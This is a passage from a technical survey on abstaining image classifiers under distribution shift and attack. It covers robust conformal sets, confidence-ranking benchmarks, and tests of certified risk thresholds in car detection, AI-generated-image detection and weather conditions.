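When a system answers only if the prediction set contains a single label, larger sets lead to more abstention, but the average set size does not reliably indicate how often the system abstains. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a method that gives one label for half the images and all 1,000 for the rest has an average set size of about 500, and the system answers half the time. If the method instead gives 100 labels for every image, the average falls to 100, but the system never answers.

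In an experiment on street scenes, Zargarbashi and colleagues marked every pixel that might show a pedestrian, aiming to miss at most 15% of pedestrian pixels on average. Pedestrians took up 1.6% of the images. The ordinary method marked 18.9% of the pixels and the version robust to r = 0.06 marked 25.2%, so robustness increased the marked area by a third.

More abstention also weakens the sets' guarantee about the answers. With a 5% miss rate, the upper bound on selective risk rises from 10% to 25% if robust sets reduce coverage from 50% to 20%. An attacker can also enlarge the sets, because the guarantee doesn't limit their size.

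Users who want to keep small sets can instead calculate how far an attack could lower the containment rate. Massena and colleagues use a second labelled set to calculate a lower limit on the containment rate of ordinary sets under attack, valid for all distances at once. They found that an earlier guarantee of this kind, and a later one that followed it, contained a mathematical mistake similar to overfitting. Using separate data for the calculation avoids this mistake.

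### Whether image networks meet the assumptions

Each result adds something to the ordinary guarantee's requirements or replaces one of them.

| Result | What it assumes | Do image networks meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| PQ learning | Labels follow a rule from a class of limited VC dimension; a batch of unlabelled test inputs is available | The batch is sometimes available, but the class is far too large |
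| Abstaining in a stream | The same kind of rule; correct labels arrive during use | Rarely |
| Tramèr's reduction | A robust detector already exists; computing time is unlimited | It applies to any network, but gives no usable system |
| Trade-off between errors | The classifier and the attack stay fixed | The classifier often does, but a capable attacker adapts |
| Robust conformal sets | Every altered image is within r of one from the calibration source | Only for very small alterations |

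For PQ learning, the main obstacle is the VC dimension d, which for typical networks is at least on the order of the number of weights and so runs into the millions. With d at one million, reducing ε to 5% would take about 80 billion labelled images. With less data, step 2 of Rejectron could find a network that agrees with h on every training image and disagrees with it on every test image, because a large network can fit almost any labels. Rejectron would then reject the whole batch, even if the test images came from the same distribution as the training images.

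Limiting the size of the weights can replace the limit on VC dimension. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that predict a number, using a learner that may reject the whole test set. The learner is fast for networks with one hidden layer of smooth units. For a general class of deeper networks, its running time grows as 2 to the power of k^1.5 · 2^(t−1)/ε, ignoring logarithms and constants, where k is the number of units in the first layer, t is the depth and ε is the permitted excess error. With 64 units, ten layers and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 2.6 million.

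Robust conformal sets come closest to practical use, because smoothing works with any network and needs no assumption about how labels arise. But they require the images to be exchangeable before the attack, so they offer no protection against a new scanner or a new disease. They also allow for only tiny alterations. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a straight-line distance limit of 0.25, an attacker can change every value in a standard ImageNet picture by only about a sixth of one brightness step, or a single value by 64 steps. The coloured rectangles that spammers use to get explicit images past filters far exceed that limit.

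## Benchmark experiments on corrupted, shifted and unfamiliar images

The proofs limit how far a shift can raise the error rate, but they don't show how a particular network will handle a blurry photograph. Researchers test this with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of altered or unfamiliar images with known labels. Nearly all benchmark studies measure ranking, meaning how well the confidence score places right answers above wrong ones as the images change. They don't test whether the guarantee for a certified threshold still holds.

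A threshold can let through more errors after a shift even if the network still ranks its answers well. In the cats and dogs example, the network answered four of the ten photographs at a threshold of 0.90 and made no errors. Suppose a new camera makes it more confident about every photograph, so that seven now score above 0.90. The order hasn't changed, so AURC is still 0.128, but one of the seven answers is wrong and the selective risk is 14%.

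Evidence that shift also harms ranking dates to at least 2019, when Ovadia and colleagues reported in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that many measures of uncertainty get worse under shift. More recently, researchers have tried to separate the causes.

### The gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot compare each system with a perfect ranking, which places every image the network gets right ahead of any it gets wrong. If the network's accuracy is a, a perfect ranking gives no errors up to coverage a, and a selective risk of 1 − a/c at any higher coverage c. With 90% accuracy and 95% coverage, for example, even a perfect ranking gives an error rate of 5.3%. The gap is the real system's selective risk minus this minimum. Its average over all coverages is the excess AURC, which for the cats and dogs is 0.128 − 0.065 = 0.063.

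They trace the gap to five sources:

- **Label noise.** Some images are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier gets a share of them wrong.
- **Approximation error.** The network is less accurate than the best possible classifier on the images it answers.
- **Ranking error.** The score picks the wrong images to answer. The size of this error is the network's accuracy on the images it is most likely to get right, minus its accuracy on the same number of images that it actually answers.
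- **Sampling noise.** A finite test set of n images gives an uncertain estimate, with an error of order √(ln(1/δ)/n).
- **Practical slack.** This covers imperfect training and distribution shift.

Their theorem bounds the gap by the sum of these terms, but it needs a correction because the printed formula for approximation error doesn't match its description. Suppose there are two labels and the network always predicts the first, which has a 30% chance of being correct on every image. At 30% coverage the gap is 70 percentage points, but the printed terms add up to only 30. The missing 40 points are included if approximation error instead measures how far the network's accuracy falls short of the best possible.

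With that correction the bound holds, but label noise and approximation error alone then add up to the whole selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap. A single mistake can therefore count under several terms. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact, and the list is more useful for identifying causes of the gap than for dividing the gap among them.

### Recalibrating and re-ranking

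Recalibration adjusts confidence scores to match the network's accuracy, so that predictions with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. If the adjustment preserves the order of the scores, the system classifies the same images at each level of coverage, so the gap can't change.

Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides all the logits by a number T. This can change how images rank by confidence when there are three or more classes, but not when there are two. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which one image has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.58 and 0.51, but at T = 3 they are 0.41 and 0.43, so the second image now ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare.

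Rabanser's thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives results for three networks on CIFAR-100. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of images with similar confidence.

| Method | Small network: excess AURC | Small network: calibration error | ResNet-18: excess AURC | ResNet-18: calibration error | WideResNet-50: excess AURC | WideResNet-50: calibration error |
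|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

Temperature scaling nearly eliminated the small network's calibration error but barely changed its confidence ranking. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training, helped a little. Averaging five separately trained networks cut the excess AURC by 16 to 24%, though part of that reduction may come from higher accuracy.

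Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small second network to predict a ResNet-18's mistakes from its features. If the second network predicts mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features contain information that the confidence ranking doesn't use. On CIFAR-10 it had almost no advantage. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, it did much better than ordinary and temperature-scaled softmax scores but hardly better than the ensemble.

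However, their claim that temperature scaling barely matters holds only for some networks and temperatures. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, proved that as the temperature falls towards zero, the softmax ranking approaches a ranking by margin, the difference between the two largest logits. For EVA, a large pretrained network, using the margin lowered AURC on ImageNet from 3.38% to 2.39%. A temperature that improves calibration may therefore be a poor choice for ranking.

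Some users also want the confidence on answered images to be accurate. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay made this the aim of abstention in *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022). Suppose a network gives a confidence of 0.8 to both photographs and sketches, but gets 80% of the photographs and 50% of the sketches right. A rejector designed for this would drop the sketches. But it might keep photographs with a confidence of 0.55 if the network gets 55% of them right, so the error rate on answered images could stay high.

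*Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) combines this kind of rejector with recalibration of the images it accepts. One test used RxRx1, a set of cell images on which accuracy was 18% for the validation images and 27% for the test images because of differences between laboratory batches. Another applied a rejector trained on clean CIFAR-100 images to corrupted ones. Choosing which images to answer wasn't enough to lower the calibration error without recalibration. On RxRx1, fitting the recalibration first and then the rejector worked better than fitting them together, probably because the shift had changed the best temperature for the accepted images.

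### Corrupted photographs and another hospital

CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Rabanser and Papernot pooled all 15 kinds at each level. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* reports an excess AURC of 0.004 on clean images and 0.106 at the highest severity, about 26 times as much.

Some of this increase would happen even if the score ranked predictions as well as before, because lower accuracy means there are more errors that could be ranked above correct predictions. At accuracy a, a random score has an excess AURC of −a · ln(a), which is 0.049 at 95% accuracy and 0.25 at 70%. Dividing the measured excess AURC by this value gives the normalised AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one.

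A ResNet-18 classifies about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so its normalised AURC there is about 0.08. Since −a · ln(a) never exceeds 0.37, a ranking of the same quality would have an excess AURC of at most 0.03 at any accuracy a. The measured excess AURC is more than three times that, so the ranking itself must have become much worse.

They also tested a natural shift using Camelyon17, a collection of tissue-slide images for detecting cancer. The test slides came from a different hospital system than the training slides, and the curve again moved further from the perfect one. They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy images under such shifts, and recommend pairing it with a method that detects the shift.

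### Three kinds of error in one test

A deployed system can make errors on ordinary images, altered images and images of unknown classes. Earlier studies mostly tested these separately. Liang and colleagues argue that separate testing is misleading, because a perfect detector of unknown classes would still miss errors on ordinary images, and an imperfect one may also reject images that the network classifies correctly.

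Their main test used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, 19 corrupted copies of each at medium severity, and 17,256 photographs of classes that aren't in ImageNet. EVA gets 88.8% of the ordinary images right and necessarily gets every image of an unknown class wrong. The table shows AURC, in percent.

| Score | Ordinary images | With corrupted copies | With unknown classes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
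| Margin | 2.39 | 4.77 | 11.7 | 5.43 |
| Largest softmax probability | 3.38 | 5.93 | 12.6 | 6.56 |
| SIRC (softmax combined with a feature score) | 3.36 | 5.83 | 13.7 | 6.52 |
| Distance to nearest familiar images | 4.58 | 6.78 | 10.8 | 7.16 |
| Largest logit | 4.57 | 7.64 | 14.9 | 8.33 |

The nearest-neighbour distance did best when the test added only unknown classes, but it was worse than softmax at ranking ordinary errors, probably because many of these are typical-looking images with ambiguous labels. Its advantage disappeared in the full mixture, where unknown classes made up only 1.7% of the images, compared with 26% without the corrupted copies.

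A stricter softmax threshold didn't help either. With unknown classes added, EVA's selective risk with softmax selection rose steeply as coverage approached zero, almost to the error rate at full coverage. Averaged over coverages up to 10%, this risk was 13.1% for softmax and 1.0% for the margin. Raising a softmax threshold in response to errors could therefore have made the remaining answers less reliable.

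Corruption also makes images from unfamiliar classes harder to detect. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested two small vision transformers with ImageNet as the familiar data and a softmax threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. When the images were clean, the threshold accepted 70% of unfamiliar images for one network and 60% for the other. Under the most severe corruptions, these figures rose to 90% and 85%.

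### Why the best rejector depends on the mix

Suppose a share u of deployment images belong to unknown classes. For an image x, let p be the probability that the network's label is right if the class is a known one, and let r be how much more common such images are among unknown classes than among known ones. The probability of a wrong answer is

v + (1 − v)(1 − p), where v = u · r / (u · r + 1 − u)

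Here v is the probability that x belongs to an unknown class. A typical-looking but ambiguous photograph might have p = 0.7 and r = 0.1, while an odd-looking one on which the network is confident might have p = 0.99 and r = 5.

| Share of unknown classes | Chance of error, ambiguous photograph | Chance of error, odd-looking photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 6% |
| 20% | 32% | 56% |

The system should reject the ambiguous photograph first in one deployment and the odd-looking one first in the other, so a score that does not depend on u cannot rank them correctly in both.

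Xia and Bouganis (2022) try to serve both purposes with SIRC, which combines the largest softmax probability S with a score F that measures how familiar the features are:

−(1 − S) · (1 + exp(−b(F − a)))

They set a to three standard deviations below the average F of familiar images, and b to one divided by the standard deviation. The second factor is then about 1.05 for an average familiar image and 21 for an unfamiliar image six standard deviations below average. If the unfamiliar image has a softmax value of 0.99, it ranks the same as an average familiar image with a value of 0.80. But if its softmax value is 0.9999, it ranks the same as one with 0.998, so extreme confidence largely cancels the correction.

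SIRC did worse than plain softmax in other researchers' combined tests. Liang and colleagues found it slightly worse when they added unknown classes. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, tested EVA on four sets of unfamiliar images and found average AURCs of 8.96% for SIRC and 8.20% for softmax. They group SIRC with a method by Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), which also treats familiar and unfamiliar images separately before combining the scores. Heng and Soh argue that such methods mostly target unknown classes and need adaptation for covariate shift.

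### Scores built from likelihood ratios

Heng and Soh treat every error alike, whatever caused it. They start from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best score as

p_right(x) / p_wrong(x)

This ratio compares how common images like x are among those the network gets right and among those it gets wrong. Of all the rules that reject the same share of right answers, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones. The ratio ranks images in the same order as the probability of a right answer. If the network is right 90% of the time, the overall odds are 9 to 1. If images like x are one third as common among the right answers as among the wrong ones, the odds for x are 3 to 1, or a 75% chance of being right.

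The true ratio is unknown, so they estimate it from training images. They split these into images the network labels correctly and images it labels incorrectly, then measure how far a new image's features are from the nearest ones in each group. One version, Δ-KNN, averages the logarithms of the distances to the k nearest images in each group and takes the difference between the two averages. Another, Δ-MDS, summarises each group as bell-shaped clusters, one per class, and compares the distances to the nearest cluster in each group. The best average results come from adding the margin to Δ-KNN for CLIP and to Δ-MDS for EVA and the ResNet-50.

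They tested three networks, EVA, a ResNet-50 and CLIP, on ImageNet alone and on three mixtures of ImageNet with other images: new photographs collected to match the originals, sketches, and images with the most severe corruptions. EVA and the ResNet-50 were trained with labels, while CLIP learns from images paired with text and classifies an image by comparing it with a description of each class. The table gives averages over the four tests, with AURC in percent and the normalised value in brackets.

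| Score | ResNet-50 | EVA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 16.5 (0.226) | 5.43 (0.264) | 11.5 (0.479) |
| Margin | 16.2 (0.207) | 4.11 (0.172) | 7.39 (0.239) |
| Distance to nearest training images | 36.4 (0.940) | 5.56 (0.282) | 13.1 (0.567) |
| Δ-KNN | 25.3 (0.521) | 4.31 (0.188) | 7.32 (0.235) |
| Δ-KNN plus margin | 16.0 (0.202) | 4.00 (0.166) | 6.43 (0.187) |
| Δ-MDS plus margin | 15.8 (0.195) | 3.86 (0.157) | 6.51 (0.193) |

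Comparing right and wrong neighbours clearly improves on plain distance, but on the ResNet-50 this score is far worse than softmax. Much of the combined scores' improvement over softmax comes from the margin, which needs no training images. Adding Δ-KNN makes a clear further difference only for CLIP. On the mixture with sketches, the ResNet-50's plain softmax score beats every combination.

The theory also does not guarantee that the estimated ratio is optimal under shift. The ratio is optimal if the densities describe deployment images, but Heng and Soh estimate them from training images. A shift that moves the features can therefore make the estimate wrong, as it can any other score.

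Their tests with unknown classes partly confirm the conflict that Liang and colleagues found. For EVA, a distance score that fits a bell-shaped cluster to each class beat softmax with unknown classes (an AURC of 6.60% against 8.20%, where lower is better) but did worse on ordinary ImageNet images (4.01% against 3.32%). Δ-MDS beat softmax in both tests, with 5.70% and 2.56%, so a better score can ease the conflict, even though the ideal order still depends on the mix. For CLIP there was no conflict, because softmax beat the plain distance scores in both tests.

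### Whether larger networks rank their errors better

The same comparison suggests that large pretrained networks have an advantage mainly because they make fewer errors. EVA's softmax AURC was two thirds lower than the ResNet-50's, but its normalised value was slightly higher, at 0.264 compared with 0.226. With the margin score, EVA's normalised value was lower, at 0.172 compared with 0.207. CLIP's normalised value was worse than the ResNet-50's with both scores. These networks also differ in training data and method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

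*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reports that DINOv2's confidence ranking still falls substantially short of a perfect one under shift. With softmax scores, its excess AURC was between 0.045 and 0.071 on four groups of corruptions, 0.104 on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and 0.205 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them. On ImageNet-A, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one only 73% of the time.

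Larger networks seem to recognise unfamiliar images better. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), the average AUROC over nine comparisons was 98.4% for a small DINOv3 network, 99.0% for a medium one and 99.4% for a large one. In the hardest comparison, AUROC rose from 86.4% to 97.0%. These scores measure only how well a network separates familiar from unfamiliar images, so they don't show whether the larger networks rank ordinary errors better.

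The clearest test of model size alone is in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026), which tested conformal sets on sketches of ImageNet classes, using several sizes of CLIP and two similar model families. For these models, size improved accuracy but did not repair the failures under shift. CLIP's accuracy rose from 48% to 61% with size, and its average set shrank from 26.7 labels to 15.2. But the overall containment rate stayed between 85% and 87% for all three families, and 10 to 13% of classes remained below the minimum containment rate set for the test.

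### Shifts chosen in advance

The people who build a benchmark choose what changes and by how much. Liang and colleagues also tested a network on iWildCam, a set of animal photographs from automatic cameras. Adding images from new locations, which made up 84% of the combined test, raised the softmax AURC only from 10.0% to 10.1%. This result is reassuring for someone planning to move a camera, but it isn't evidence about other changes, such as fog on the lens. Similarly, the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C aren't a random sample of the changes that real systems encounter, so an average over them isn't an estimate of the error rate in use.

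Mixing clean and altered images can make a confidence score look better than it would in a deployment where every image is altered. CLIP's normalised AURC with softmax improved from 0.542 on ImageNet alone to 0.328 after Heng and Soh added severely corrupted images. This is probably because corrupted images tend to have both lower confidence scores and more errors, so separating them from clean images improves the AURC. That separation doesn't help if every image comes from the same damaged camera.

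Researchers can also tune a method to the shifts in their tests. Liang and colleagues used two neighbours for the distance score because that number worked best in their experiments, and they found the results very sensitive to this choice. An operator would have to choose the number before knowing the shift, and would also have to fix a threshold, whereas AURC averages over all thresholds on the test images. Liang and colleagues say their results measure each score's potential, and they leave the choice of threshold to future work.

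## Tests of certified thresholds carried into new conditions

To test the guarantee directly, researchers certify a threshold on data from one condition, keep it unchanged in another, and count the violations there. Few studies have done this. Gogulapati, for example, named ShiftGuard with distribution shift in mind but tested the certified thresholds only on clean CIFAR-10 images. The most informative tests are on detectors of AI-generated images and on car detectors in changing conditions.

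### Random splits and grouped splits

Zhou and Wang isolated the effect of shift by splitting the same data in two ways. They simulated six groups of inputs that differed in how common errors were (from 5% to 45%), how well the score separated errors from correct answers, and how high the scores tended to be. The random split puts all six groups in both the calibration and test data, while the grouped split calibrates on three groups and tests on the other three. Both splits use the same certification rules, so any extra violations in the grouped split must come from the shift.

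The failure probability was 10%, and each figure in the table comes from 100 runs.

| Threshold | Target risk | Violations, random split | Violations, grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified with the binomial bound | 5% | 0% | 11% |
| Certified with the binomial bound | 10% | 0% | 27% |
| Certified with the binomial bound | 20% | 1% | 30% |
| Uncertified | 10% | 49% | 49% |

A second certified rule, based on a different upper bound, had violations in at most 1% of random splits and in 9 to 29% of grouped splits. With the binomial bound and a 10% target, the 95% confidence interval for the grouped violation rate is 19% to 37%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 11% violation rate at the strictest target is compatible with the allowed rate. At the 10% target, coverage was 64% in random splits and 62% in grouped splits, so monitoring the abstention rate would have given almost no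 warning of the violations.

The uncertified threshold, chosen only because it met the target on the calibration data, failed in about half of the runs with or without a shift. Testing only uncertified thresholds could therefore easily lead researchers to blame a shift for failures that would have happened anyway. Zhou and Wang saw the same contrast on real data. In random splits, uncertified thresholds for detecting AI-generated images failed 34 to 52% of the time, while the certified rules failed in 2 of 3,000 runs on images and sounds combined. Yu and Liu likewise report that only one test run exceeded its target, by 0.25 percentage points, on six tasks under ordinary splits.

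### Which groups the calibration data lack

Zhou and Wang tested a detector of AI-generated images that either accepts an image as real or abstains. Accepting a fake counts as an error. They used 800 real photographs and 100 fakes from each of seven image generators. They calibrated the detector on real images and fakes from four generators, then tested it on real images and fakes from the other three. At a 20% target, the share of runs that violated the target rose from 0% with random splits to 6% with unseen generators, within the allowed 10%.

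In a longer series of 100 runs, violations depended almost entirely on which generators were missing from the calibration data. Zhou and Wang name VQDM, ADM and Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the three hardest. The certified threshold failed in none of the runs that tested at most one of these, in 21% of the runs that tested two, and in all of the runs that tested all three.

Only one of the 35 ways to choose three generators from seven contains all three hard ones, so the 100% figure probably rests on about three runs. The "hardest" three may also have been chosen partly in hindsight, since they exclude Midjourney, which had one of the two highest shares of accepted fakes. The pattern is still believable, because the guarantee covers only the average risk over the calibration mix. If an easy group has a risk of 2% and a hard one has 25%, the overall risk is 4.3% when the hard group supplies a tenth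 of the answers and 13.5% when it supplies half.

The fakes an operator receives come from whichever generators people are using, not from a random sample of generators. For a given mix, the threshold either meets its target or doesn't, so an average violation rate over many possible mixes is a poor guide to any one deployment. Zhou and Wang found a similar dependence on a single group in recordings of industrial machines. With a 40% target, certified thresholds failed in 63% of the runs that tested on valves after calibrating without them, and in none of the other runs.

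### Car detection at other distances, in rain and on other data

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, carried thresholds from one set of real driving conditions to another. Their detector uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and draws a three-dimensional box around each car it finds. Four separately trained networks propose boxes. One uncertainty score, the spatial indicator, rises as the four boxes overlap less. Another, the existence indicator, rises as the networks become less confident that a car is there. The system drops any detection whose score is above a threshold.

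The limit applies to the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones in each frame, averaged over frames. This is close to selective risk, except that one frame can contain many answers. Patel and Jung selected each threshold with the fixed-order procedure from *Learn then Test* and a failure probability of 5%. They then applied each threshold unchanged in another condition and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there. The limit holds in the new condition if the whole interval is below it, and is broken if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the test is undecided. This is more informative than counting violations because it distinguishes a broken limit from a violation due to chance in the test set.

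They applied thresholds certified in one condition to another, in both directions, between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between KITTI and nuScenes, two public driving datasets with different sensors. Each dataset had its own trained detector, so the change of dataset was a control in which many things differed at once. With two uncertainty scores, three limits and five random splits, this gave 240 outcomes.

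When every frame was treated as an independent observation, 168 of the 240 outcomes were decided. Only moving the spatial threshold from nuScenes to KITTI broke the 1% limit on all five splits. Rain never broke that limit. Moving to far cars or to rain broke the looser 10% limit on at least four of five splits for at least one of the two scores, while moving in the opposite direction kept it every time.

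Many of the thresholds that stayed within the 1% limit were of little practical use because they accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, and one accepted almost none. A frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones, so a system that drops everything meets every limit. Patel and Jung therefore report the share of correct detections accepted by each threshold that met the limit.

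### Four changes that can break a limit

A short formula shows how most of these failures arise. Let π be the share of all detections that are wrong, F the share of wrong detections that the threshold accepts, and T the share of correct detections that it accepts. The share of wrong detections among all accepted ones is then

πF / (πF + (1 − π)T)

Patel and Jung list four changes that can push the error rate above its limit. The first is weaker separation between wrong and correct detections: their scores become more similar, so F rises relative to T. The second is a larger share of wrong detections, which raises π even if the threshold treats each kind as before. The third is a shift in the scores, which leaves a fixed threshold at a different point in the ranking. The fourth is a change in how wrong detections are spread over frames, which matters only because their limit is an average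 over frames.

AUROC here measures how well the score ranks wrong detections as more uncertain than correct ones, so it falls only when the score separates the two less well. Each arrow in the table points from the condition in which the threshold was selected to the condition in which it was used.

| Transfer | AUROC | Wrong detections, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
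| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain, the ranking didn't get worse, and the threshold accepted nearly the same shares of correct and wrong detections as in clear weather. But wrong detections became more common, with π rising from 33% to 42%. In clear weather, 12% of accepted detections were wrong. If F/T stays the same, the formula predicts 17% in rain, which is what Patel and Jung measured, so the rise in π can explain the increase by itself.

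The average share of wrong detections per frame rose further, from 0.09 to 0.17, because the wrong detections were also spread differently. Suppose one frame has 18 accepted detections, another has 2, and two of the 20 are wrong. The average share per frame is 5.6% if both errors are in the first frame and 50% if both are in the second, although the overall share is 10% either way. An image classifier that gives one answer per image doesn't have this problem, though it would if the limit applied to an average over patients or cameras.

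A threshold set on nuScenes was too lenient on KITTI because the spatial indicator's values were lower there, even though it ranked detections much better. At the 10% limit, the threshold accepted about 25% of wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes. A new threshold can correct for this kind of shift in scores. If the scores separate correct from wrong detections less well, or if wrong detections become more common, a new threshold can still meet the limit, but only by rejecting more correct detections.

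These comparisons don't prove that rain itself caused the failures, because the rain scenes also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic.

### Frames that are not independent

The confidence intervals behind these results assume independent observations, but video frames are far from independent. A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds, with a labelled frame every half second. If the detector mistakes a wall for a car in one frame, it will probably do so again in the next.

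When Patel and Jung counted each continuous recording as one observation, they could decide only 5 of the 240 outcomes. All five were on nuScenes and showed that the 10% limit held. No transfer showed a broken limit. The frame-level findings are therefore patterns in these particular recordings and have no valid error probability.

So little could be decided because there were too few independent recordings. By the zero-error formula from the first section, a 1% limit requires at least 299 independent recordings without a mistake to select a threshold, and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes. Each half of the rain data had between 9 and 12 scenes, and even 12 scenes without a mistake couldn't support a limit below 22%.

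In another check, Patel and Jung assigned each recording entirely to either the selection data or the test data, but still counted each frame separately. The transfers that had exceeded their limits on at least four of five splits did so again. The failures are therefore unlikely to have come from near-identical frames in both sets, though the number of recordings was as small as before.

The effective sample size probably lies between the two counts. For clustered data, statisticians often estimate it by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between two observations in the same cluster. With 40 frames per scene and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 8.8, so 6,000 frames carry about as much information as 680 independent ones. Even scenes aren't fully independent, because several nuScenes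 scenes can come from the same drive.

The same problem affects wildlife and satellite images. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), which tests animal classifiers on automatic wildlife cameras, treats pictures from one camera as dependent and resamples whole camera sites to get its confidence intervals. In satellite images, neighbouring pixels are correlated. *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?* (2026) estimates that an image n pixels wide and high holds roughly n²/r² independent samples, where r is the distance over which pixels are correlated. For n = 1,000 and r = 20, that is 2,500 samples instead of a million. The paper's simulations also confirm that a random split makes a classifier look more accurate than it is on new images. A certificate based on dependent images can therefore be unreliable even before any shift occurs.

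### Camera detectors in fog and at night

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, ran a similar test with an ordinary camera and YOLOv8x, a widely used object detector. They set a limit on missed objects, since a missed pedestrian can be worse than a false alarm. The detector must keep enough low-confidence boxes to miss at most 20% of the objects in an image on average, so a more cautious threshold here is a lower one.

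A single threshold calibrated on images of fog, rain, snow and sand together missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits. The calibration data included fog, but the easier conditions offset it in the average. Zhou and Wang found the same weakness with generators. It matters here because a car can spend a whole journey in fog.

A threshold calibrated only on images from clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. The method guarantees a miss rate of at most 20% only on average, but these rates are far enough above 20% to be a clear failure.

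### Using the strictest threshold of any group

If the calibration data come in known groups, the operator can certify a threshold for each group and use the strictest one everywhere, which requires no labels from deployment. A threshold that meets the target in every group also meets it in any mix of those groups, because the overall risk is an average of the group risks. Using the strictest threshold usually helps, but it isn't guaranteed to meet the target in every group, since selective risk can rise as a threshold becomes stricter.

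In Zhou and Wang's simulations with a 10% target, this cut violations on unseen groups from 27% to 1% of runs, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. With a 20% target, violations fell from 30% to 7% and coverage from 90% to 28%. On AI-generated images with a 40% target, it removed every observed violation but reduced coverage from 70% to 3%. Runs in which the system answers nothing count as free of violations, so part of the apparent improvement comes from systems that had almost stopped answering.

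Coverage falls because the hardest group sets the threshold for all the others and each group has only its own calibration data. With three groups of 200 points each, every group needs about 39 accepted points without an error for a certificate at a 20% target. The method also has no guarantee for a group that is harder than any in the calibration data. Applying the method to uncertified thresholds still left violations in 20 to 23% of runs.

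Certifying more groups takes more data per group, but the margin between the true error rate and the target has a larger effect. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many accepted examples are needed for an 80% chance of certifying a 10% error target with a 5% failure probability. If the true error rate is 5%, one group needs 179 examples, and fifty groups need 450 each. If the true error rate is 9%, fifty groups need 13,407 each.

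Patel and Jung tried a safer version in which a single threshold had to pass the selection test for both near and far cars. It never broke a limit in their tests, but it kept fewer correct detections at near distance than a threshold chosen for near cars alone.

### Calibrating again in each condition

Fresh labelled data from the new condition can restore the guarantee there. Taylor and colleagues calibrated a separate threshold for each kind of weather, which brought the share of missed objects in the fog, rain, snow and sand images down to between 18.8% and 19.4%, within the 20% limit. These thresholds produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. At night, meeting the same limit meant accepting between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, which seems impractical for a working car.

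Even with fresh labels, recalibration could not bring the share of missed objects below 11 to 18%, because the detector did not find those objects at any threshold. The system must also know which condition it is in, and Taylor and colleagues could not reliably identify fog from the camera alone.

How much recalibration helps depends on the type of shift. Priye and colleagues tested this on software that routes users' written requests and should abstain on those outside its scope. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, the error rate among the software's answers reached 24.7%. Reweighting with the exact proportions reduced it to 6.5% without new labels, at 45.5% coverage. Reweighting can't correct a second type of shift they tested, in which the correct answers change but the mix of inputs stays the same. At a shift severity of 5%, recalibrating with fresh labels lowered the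 error rate to 8.7% but roughly halved coverage. At 10%, the recalibrated system abstained on everything.

Reweighting also loses most of its value when the new inputs barely resemble the old ones. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested prediction intervals for quantities such as the strength of concrete older than any in the training data. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. Under the hardest shifts, the 11 methods that always give an interval averaged between 40% and 75%. Weighted conformal prediction abstained on 85% of cases and stayed near 95% overall on the rest. On concrete, the few intervals it gave contained the true value only 67% of the time. Exact weights led to as much abstention as estimated ones, so a shortage of relevant calibration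 data caused the abstention.

### Monitoring the risk during use

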